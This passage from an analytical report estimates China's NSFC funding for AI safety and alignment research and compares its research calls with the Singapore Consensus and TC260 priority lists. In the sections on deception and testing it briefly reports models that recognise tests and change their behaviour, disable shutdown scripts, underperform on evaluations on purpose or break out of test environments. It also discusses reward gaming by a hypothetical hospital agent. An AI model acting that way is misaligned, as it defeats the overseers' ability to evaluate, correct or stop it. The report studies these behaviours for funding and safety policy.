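The total is about $3 million. Including the generative AI call's direction on automatic evaluation, which has harmlessness as one of its six qualities, would add 0.5 million yuan.

The explainable AI plan provides just over half of this money, although it is five to six times as large as the two special calls combined. The plan had no security direction in 2025 or 2026, so the estimate for those rounds is zero.

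Much of the total is for encryption and other ways to protect data. Only two directions mention aligning models with human values. Under the even split, the one in the generative AI call would get 0.5 million yuan, and the one in the data science call, which also covers detecting AI-generated content, would get about 2.9 million. Explicit alignment research would therefore get at most 3.4 million yuan, or about $500,000.

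The real figures could easily be different because the number of grants is so small. Suppose each of the 25 cultivation grants in the NSFC's 2024 round had a 1 in 11 chance of going to security, independently of the others. The average would be 2.3 grants, but the chance of none at all would be

$$\left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^{25} \approx 9\%$$

and the chance of five or more would be about 7%. So security could plausibly have received anything from nothing to 4 million yuan in that round. The 2022 privacy direction is even less certain, since there were only six to eight key support grants for six directions, and the NSFC also allowed proposals outside the list.

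Spreading each grant evenly over its planned duration gives the amount available for security and alignment research each year.

| Year | Estimated money for security and alignment (million yuan) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.6–2.1 |
| 2024 | 2.7–3.3 |
| 2025 | 7.4–8.0 |
| 2026 | 6.4–6.8 |
| 2027 | 0.6 |
| 2028 | 0 |

Targeted funding will drop sharply at the end of 2026, when the data science grants, the 2022 privacy grants and the 2023 cultivation grants all end. Unless the NSFC issues a new call, the only targeted funding left in 2027 will be for the security projects from the plan's 2024 round. Groups that used the expiring grants to hire people will have to find other money or let them go.

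### A broader definition

The estimate more than doubles if "trustworthy AI" includes the theory of why deep learning works and methods that join rules or logic to learning. In 2024, for example, three of the 11 cultivation directions and one of the eight key support directions fit this description, which adds

$$\frac{3}{11} \times 20 + \frac{1}{8} \times 18 \approx 7.7$$

million yuan. The same method adds 8 to 10 million in 2022, 6 to 7 million in 2023, about 4 million in 2025 and 3 to 5 million in 2026. The generative AI call's direction on how new abilities emerge adds 0.5 million. The broader total is then about 48 to 56 million yuan.

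Two borderline projects make a large difference to the total. The 2025 project to separate a model's memory from its reasoning, which might make models more explainable, would get 8 to 12 million yuan. The 2026 project on a world model that must help robots plan within a limit on risk would get 3 to 5 million. Including both raises the total to between 59 and 73 million.

The widest estimate is 189 to 229 million yuan, about ten times the narrow one. It counts the entire explainable AI plan, including its projects on fusion reactors and aircraft engines, and the safety directions in the special calls. The choice of definition affects the total much more than whether the NSFC awarded 20 or 25 small grants in a given year. People can argue that China spends a lot or a little on trustworthy AI by quoting the widest or narrowest figure, without getting the arithmetic wrong.

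The middle figure is probably the fairest for explainable AI, since the NSFC uses the term to include a theory of training. The narrow figure is better for estimating how much the NSFC has set aside to stop models from doing harm, though even that includes a good deal of encryption research.

### What one grant is worth

A grant's total can be misleading because some grants last five times as long as others.

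| Grant | Direct costs (yuan) | Years | Per year (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young scientist, class C | 300,000, including overheads | 3 | 100,000 |
| General project in information sciences, 2025 | 500,000 | 4 | 125,000 |
| Cultivation project, 2025 | 400,000 | 3 | 133,000 |
| Cultivation project, 2022–2024 | Up to 800,000 | 3 | Up to 267,000 |
| Generative AI call | 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 |
| Key support project, 2026 | 2 million | 3 | 667,000 |
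| Key support project, 2022–2025 | 3 million | 4 | 750,000 |
| Integration project, 2026 | 3–5 million | 3 | 1–1.7 million |
| Data science call, if it made 12 grants | 2.9 million | 2 | 1.5 million |
| Integration project, 2025 | 8–12 million | 4 | 2–3 million |
| Major project | Up to 15 million | 5 | Up to 3 million |

Standing key projects are probably similar in size to the key support grants in one of the NSFC's regional joint funds, which in 2025 averaged 2.6 million yuan over four years.

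The NSFC's generative AI grants paid four times as much per year as a general project. By 2025, a cultivation project on explainable AI paid hardly more per year than a general project and ended a year sooner. Both types of project count towards a senior researcher's limit of two grants, so a professor with room for one more had little financial reason to choose a cultivation project.

None of the smaller grants pays for much training of large models. The 2025 memory project needs a training run of about 78,000 chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier, which would cost about 780,000 yuan if a chip rents for 10 yuan an hour. An integration grant would cover several such runs, but a general project grant would not cover one, even if the team spent nothing on students.

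### How much the standing grants could add

Standing grants could easily outweigh all the targeted money for security and alignment. In its 2025 accounts, the NSFC reports that the information sciences department awarded 1.24 billion yuan to new general projects and 844 million to new class C young scientist grants. If just 1% of each went to security or alignment, that would be

$$0.01 \times (1{,}238 + 844) \approx 21$$

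million yuan, as much as the high estimate for five years of targeted calls. It would take only about 25 general projects and 28 young scientist grants.

Nobody has published the actual percentage. It is probably above 1%, because attacks, privacy and robustness are popular subjects in computer science, but the department also covers chips, communications and automation. At 3%, two classes of standing grant would provide about 62 million yuan in one year. An estimate of China's AI safety spending that counts only the calls could therefore be far too low, even if every figure taken from the guidelines is correct.

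Major projects are less likely to change the total because so few of them concern trustworthy AI. However, the NSFC's interdisciplinary department planned six major projects for 2025, worth up to 15 million yuan each. A single AI safety project funded at that maximum would get nearly as much as all the targeted directions together.

General projects have become harder to win even though funding has grown. Their success rate in information sciences fell from nearly 17% in 2020 to 11.6% in 2025. Evaluators hired by the NSFC suggested considering smaller class C grants to support more young scientists if the budget cannot grow enough. Cutting each grant from 300,000 to 250,000 yuan would pay for 20% more of them. Smaller grants might be good for safety research that needs new ideas more than computing power, but they would make renting chips even harder.

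### The NSFC's whole budget

The NSFC's 2026 budget is 62.94 billion yuan, including money carried over from earlier years, contributions from joint fund partners and spending on other programmes the agency manages. A better comparison is the state's allocation for the natural science fund, which is 41.86 billion yuan ($6.15 billion), up 6.09% on 2025. The increase of 2.4 billion yuan is about ten times the planned cost of all the calls in the first table.

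Total state funding for the NSFC fell by 15% in 2026 because the foundation will spend less on the science and technology major projects it manages. The cut doesn't indicate a loss of interest in basic research or AI.

With each grant spread evenly over its life, the explainable AI plan accounts for about 39 to 47 million yuan of research in 2026, or roughly 0.1% of the state's allocation for the fund. The targeted money for security and alignment is less than 0.02% of the allocation. The grants are spread out because dividing five years of them by one year's budget would exaggerate their share.

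These percentages are low partly because the NSFC funds all of natural science and medicine. These grants' share of its AI spending would be more informative, but the NSFC divides its accounts by department and class of grant, with no separate line for AI. NSFC staff found that AI funding in 2024 was 1.55 times its 2018 level, while applications were 2.06 times and the number of grants 1.46 times their 2018 levels. The average AI grant had therefore grown by about 6%, while an applicant's chance of success had fallen by nearly 30%.

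### Comparison with the United States

The closest foreign equivalent to the NSFC is the US National Science Foundation. Its 2026 budget is $8.75 billion (Almeida, 2026, *NSF Secures $8.75 Billion in FY2026, Plans 10,000 New Research Awards*), about 40% more than the Chinese state allocates to the NSFC. A comparison with the US government's proposed 2026 budget, which would have cut the foundation's spending on biology to $225 million from $820 million in 2024, would have been much more favorable to China.

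The American agency's average award could be up to almost eight times as large as the Chinese agency's. The American agency expects to make nearly 10,000 new awards from a research budget of $7.18 billion, or up to about $718,000 per award. The true average is lower because the budget also covers other research costs. By Li's figures, the Chinese agency supported 58,800 projects in 2025 with $5.38 billion, or about $91,500 each.

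Most of that gap could come from overheads and wages. Suppose overheads add 50% to the direct costs of an American award, and a researcher there costs three times as much as in China. Then $718,000 pays for as much work as

$$\frac{718{,}000}{1.5 \times 3} \approx 160{,}000$$

dollars would in China, which is less than twice the Chinese average. The 50% and the factor of three are only illustrations, and some of the Chinese grants also include overheads. The adjustment for wages also works badly for AI, because chips do not cost a third as much in China. A Chinese grant might pay for nearly as many students as an American one and for far less computing.

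With the same adjustments, the $3 million that the NSFC set aside for security and alignment would pay for as much work in China as a $13.5 million programme would in the United States, if the work needed little computing. That is still a small sum for several years of research.

### From planned grants to actual spending

The NSFC can award less money than it planned. It can make fewer grants if reviewers dislike the proposals, as happened with the 2020 call. It can also give a team less than the stated amount, particularly where a guideline sets only a maximum.

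Projects also tend to end with part of their grant unspent. General projects that finished in 2025 had used an average of 76% of their budgets, and class C grants 79%. A typical general project of 500,000 yuan would have had about 118,000 left. If the targeted grants for security and alignment follow the same pattern, teams will have spent 14 to 16 million of the planned 19 to 21 million yuan on research by the time the grants end. They may still spend the rest on research later, since many host institutions let teams keep it.

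The NSFC could determine the total for the plan and the special calls fairly easily, because applicants must name a direction and the agency therefore knows which one each winning project chose. A list of projects with their directions and approved amounts would replace the even-split assumption with real figures, and the projects' final accounts would show how much the teams spent. The 2023 cultivation grants end on 31 December 2026, so their accounts should be complete in 2027.

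The standing grants are harder to total because someone has to judge what each project is about. Researchers could get a rough percentage from a sample of project summaries and multiply it by each discipline's total. NSFC staff already publish yearly statistics on the AI discipline. The most recent report, *Acceptance and Funding Status of Artificial Intelligence Discipline Projects* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2025), covers the 2024 round.

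## Safety questions the calls cover and leave out

A few million yuan can still do some good if it goes to the right problems. One way to judge the NSFC's choices is to compare its research directions with other people's lists of safety problems.

### Two lists for comparison

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). After a second meeting in May 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the list of priorities in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They sort the research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. The list covers only general-purpose AI, so a network that models chemical reactions falls outside it.

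Chinese scientists helped write both the list and its update. The 2026 steering committee included Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Zhou Bowen, who runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab.

The other list comes from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the country's internet regulator. TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that this version reflects growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) a year later.

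TC260's list of technical flaws looks a lot like the explainable AI plan's old security directions. The list includes poor explainability, poor robustness, bias, poisoned data, backdoors and flawed software frameworks. But TC260 also lists models that deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. In the preface, TC260 calls for vigilance over whether self-improving AI will develop beyond what people can predict and control.

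The NSFC announced its second special call five months before the first Singapore meeting, so it would be unfair to fault the 2024 calls for not following these lists. Of the plan's guidelines and the two special calls, only the plan's 2026 guideline came after both the 2025 Consensus and version 2.0 of the framework. It has less on safety than the 2024 calls did.

### What the calls name

In the table, "implied" means that the wording of a call covers part of a problem without naming it.

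| Theme | In the calls | Latest year | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Named | 2026 | The explainable AI plan |
| Adversarial robustness | Named | 2024 | The plan and both special calls |
| Privacy | Named | 2024 | The plan |
| Fairness | Named | 2024 | The plan and the data science call |
| Identifying AI-generated content | Named | 2024 | The data science call |
| Alignment with human values | Named | 2024 | Both special calls |
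| Evaluation of agents | Named | 2024 | The data science call |
| Loss of human control | Implied | 2024 | "Controllable" models |
| Deception by models | Absent | – | Detection of abnormal behaviour |
| Dangerous capabilities | Absent | – | Red teaming |

The NSFC has named seven of the ten themes at some point, but only explainability after 2024.

Another reader might mark the last two themes "implied", because a detector of abnormal behaviour could catch a model that deceives people, if deception is unusual for that model, and a red team could ask a model for help with a weapon. But an applicant who wanted to study either subject would have to explain why it fitted a research direction that doesn't mention it.

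Most of the named themes belong to the second Singapore area, building trustworthy systems. Bengio and colleagues treat tools for detecting AI-generated content as part of preparing society, and monitoring a system in use as part of control. Several of their priorities for control have no equivalent in the calls. One is to check that AI systems that supervise other AI systems are trustworthy, since developers now delegate some supervision to them. Another is to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable so that people can monitor it.

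### Why deception affects the other tests

The calls fund tests of agents, of harmlessness and of fairness. All of these tests rely on a model behaving roughly the same in a test as it does elsewhere. According to Bengio and colleagues, some models can now detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Claude 4.6's output often mentioned that it was in a test, and concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

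If an agent misbehaves in 4% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, a team will see about 4 failures in 1,000 tests instead of 40. Running another 10,000 tests of the same kind will make the estimated failure rate more precise, but it will still be about 0.4% instead of 4%.

TC260, a Chinese standards body under a state regulator, describes similar cases from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to shut down. Others deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being evaluated, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score. TC260 therefore now treats deception as a practical problem for safety testing. The NSFC's last call for research on testing agents came out nearly two years earlier.

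### Dangerous capabilities and open models

A red team checks whether a model will help with something harmful, while a test of dangerous capabilities measures how much difference that help would make. In an "uplift study", for example, 20 beginners might attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help, and another 20 without it. If nine succeed with the model and three without it, the model has raised the success rate from 15% to 45%.

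The difference matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since their refusals are easy to train away. Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They want developers to try retraining their own models to be harmful before release, to see how much harm others could do with them. They also recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data, because this is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

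None of this is in the NSFC's calls, although the second special call required teams to plan for open release. Chinese developers have a particular reason to care because, as The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports, they have increasingly promoted open-weight models, while their leading American rivals keep their weights private.

The NSFC may be the wrong agency to fund studies of how much a model helps with making a biological weapon, because it sends proposals to outside reviewers and publishes final reports. This concern doesn't apply to research on filtering data or making safeguards harder to remove, which are ordinary computer science topics.

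### Is robustness research safety research?

Research on robustness and explainability counts as safety research under TC260's definition, because the committee treats weak robustness and weak explainability as *anquan* (safety or security) risks in themselves. It is harder to say whether such research helps when a capable system pursues the wrong goal.

A hospital agent rewarded for shortening the waiting list could learn to drop patients who miss a single phone call. Adversarial training would make it drop them more reliably, and encryption would protect their records, but neither would help the hospital detect the problem.

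An explanation might reveal that a model has the wrong goal. If a manager can see that a missed call was the deciding factor, the manager can correct the goal. Explainability can therefore more reasonably be counted as research on wrong goals than robustness or privacy can, as long as the explanation accurately describes what the model did. The plan's theory of training wouldn't help the manager, though.

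There is a good reply on behalf of robustness. People increasingly supervise AI with other AI, including the reward models used in preference training, and a supervising network can make mistakes like any other. Say a reward model gives top marks to one bad answer in 1,000. A language model that writes a single answer will rarely hit on that mistake. But training amounts to a long search for answers that score well, and if it tries 2,000 independent answers, the chance of finding at least one of the mistakes is

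$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 86\%$$

Training a language model against a reward model is mathematically close to an attacker's search for an adversarial example. The search finds flaws in the reward model whether or not the language model has bad intentions. A more robust reward model would have fewer flaws to find, so work on adversarial examples could be useful for alignment.

How useful robustness research is for supervising AI systems depends on what a team makes robust. A method that works only against faint noise in photos won't transfer easily to a reward model that reads text. The plan's directions on adversarial examples didn't mention reward models or monitors, so a team could do everything the NSFC asked without helping to supervise an AI system.

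Much of this work protects only against outside attackers, but that is a weaker objection than it was a few years ago. Bengio and colleagues report a steep rise in misuse, especially in cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent. They also list the hijacking of agents through hidden instructions among the problems to solve. Because attackers are already doing harm, a funder can reasonably spend money on stopping them, as long as it doesn't assume that this also keeps AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals.

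### Do safety scores just follow capability?

Another objection is that some safety research mostly makes AI more capable, or measures progress that would have happened anyway. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested the second possibility by measuring, across dozens of chat models and safety benchmarks, how closely safety scores followed the models' general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting such gains as progress on safety.

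A simple way to measure this is to rank the models on both tests and compare the ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. If they rank 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on a test of truthfulness, the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ is 0.9, so the test adds little information to the capability score. If they rank 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, the sum is 26 and $\rho$ is −0.3, so the more capable models don't tend to resist jailbreaks better.

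Users benefit when a more capable model also tells fewer falsehoods, so an improvement on a safety test can be useful even if scores on the test correlate highly with capability. But companies already have strong reasons to build more capable models, so a public funder adds little by paying for benefits that come with them. *Safetywashing* also points out that a low correlation doesn't prove a test is good, since a badly designed test can have one too.

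A fairer measure of safety research is the gain in safety scores beyond what capability predicts. Suppose a new model scores 80 on a safety test and its predecessor scored 70. If other equally capable models average 79, the safety team can take credit for about one point of the ten-point gain.

This suggests caution about some directions in the special calls. Factual accuracy, logic and handling long documents, three of the six qualities in the NSFC's direction on automatic evaluation, will probably improve as models become more capable overall. Harmlessness is less certain to improve, since step-by-step reasoning alone did not help the Tsinghua team's model resist jailbreaks.

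More recent evidence also suggests that some kinds of safety do not improve as models become more capable. Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing and Singapore, runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Such indices can rise because models have become more capable, even if their safeguards are no worse.

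Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rabanser and others on the gap between agents' benchmark performance and how reliably they do real tasks. They also report that models now beat experts with doctorates on some tests of biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards, so misuse has become a bigger problem as models have become more capable.

None of these later sources repeats the 2024 method on newer models, so it is hard to say how many current safety tests would fail it. Still, general progress seems least likely to fix the two themes missing from the calls, deception and dangerous capabilities, because a more capable model is probably better at deceiving people and at helping an attacker.

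### What analysts say about state funding

Some years ago, Concordia AI told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research. The NSFC's calls are too small to change that judgement much. In the same article, Sixth Tone reported that Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and other Chinese academics had signed an international appeal for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety.

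In *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (ChinaTalk, October 2026), the most detailed recent account, Nick Corvino argues that the main obstacle to safety research is a lack of money, not a lack of concern. Independent safety groups in China have "basically no money", partly because the law restricts foreign donations and steers domestic ones towards causes the state approves. This leaves safety research to the government, but the main state-backed institutions, including the Shanghai AI Lab, all have other work that competes with safety for resources. China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes began in 2025 as a network of people employed elsewhere, without its own budget. Students have little besides what Corvino calls "an underfunded PhD track".

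Corvino worries that a state-led system rewards ideas the state already considers important. The NSFC's calls are an example, since a theme normally needs the support of senior scientists before a call lists it as a research direction. The essay's argument should allow for general projects, which are a partial exception.

Companies don't seem to fill the gap. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, their account of China's main AI conference, that leading Chinese developers treat safety more as a compliance matter than as a research priority.

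Britain has a fund specifically for alignment. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, the Alignment Project has £27 million for about 60 projects, some of it from companies and foundations. The average grant is about £450,000, roughly the total that the NSFC's calls set aside explicitly for alignment. This comparison leaves out any alignment work under the NSFC's standing grants, and the British project also funds work in other countries.

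Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* that Chinese policy concentrates on "real, present-day harms" and treats AI as something like electricity, which regulation can manage. The NSFC's calls fit this focus quite well, as they emphasize attacks, privacy and generated content.

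However, the official view has been changing. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Lab said on the internet regulator's website that version 2.0 of the framework had changed the core aim from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. Wang called this a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025). In September 2026, a senior official at the regulator warned of models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

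It isn't clear that President Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 AI conference will lead to research funding. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech thought it could lead either to faster technical safety research or just to tighter regulation. The NSFC's more recent calls lean towards using AI in science. University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes a call that supports generative AI in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing, with fairly small individual grants.

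Chinese scientists' public comments are about safety funding in general. The Chinese members of the Singapore steering committee helped produce a document stating that investment in capabilities continues to outpace investment in safety and calling for more public and private money. Public criticism of the NSFC's choice of directions is hard to find, perhaps because the people best placed to make it also apply for NSFC grants.

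### Unnamed themes under general grants

Chinese researchers work on the themes that the calls leave out. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers papers on agents that put the task before safety or disguise misaligned actions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers work on agents that copy themselves, defences against harmful retraining, and removing dangerous knowledge from models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers Chinese papers from early 2025 on "superalignment", the problem of aligning systems more capable than people.

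*China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Two single months are weak evidence of a trend, because conference deadlines can bunch papers together, but the counts give no sign that research shrank after the NSFC stopped naming safety themes.

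Some of the money probably comes from the NSFC's standing grants. Of the 28 key research groups that Concordia AI identified, 20 are at universities, whose staff can normally apply for general and young scientist projects. The NSFC is also awarding more grants and will fund nearly 70,000 projects in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). The safety tests from Beijing Jiaotong University show that standing grants can pay for work on language models. This doesn't prove that the NSFC funded the papers on deceptive agents, since the money could equally have come from companies, cities or the science ministry.

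Someone could settle much of this in a few weeks by checking the acknowledgements in papers from those 20 university groups for NSFC grant numbers. If most of the papers on deception and loss of control list general projects as their funding, the gaps in the calls have done little to stop established researchers from studying these topics.

The gaps could still discourage newcomers. A young lecturer who proposes to study deception in language models has no guideline to cite, and the reviewers may never have worked on the subject. A proposal on robustness would be safer, because reviewers know that subject well.
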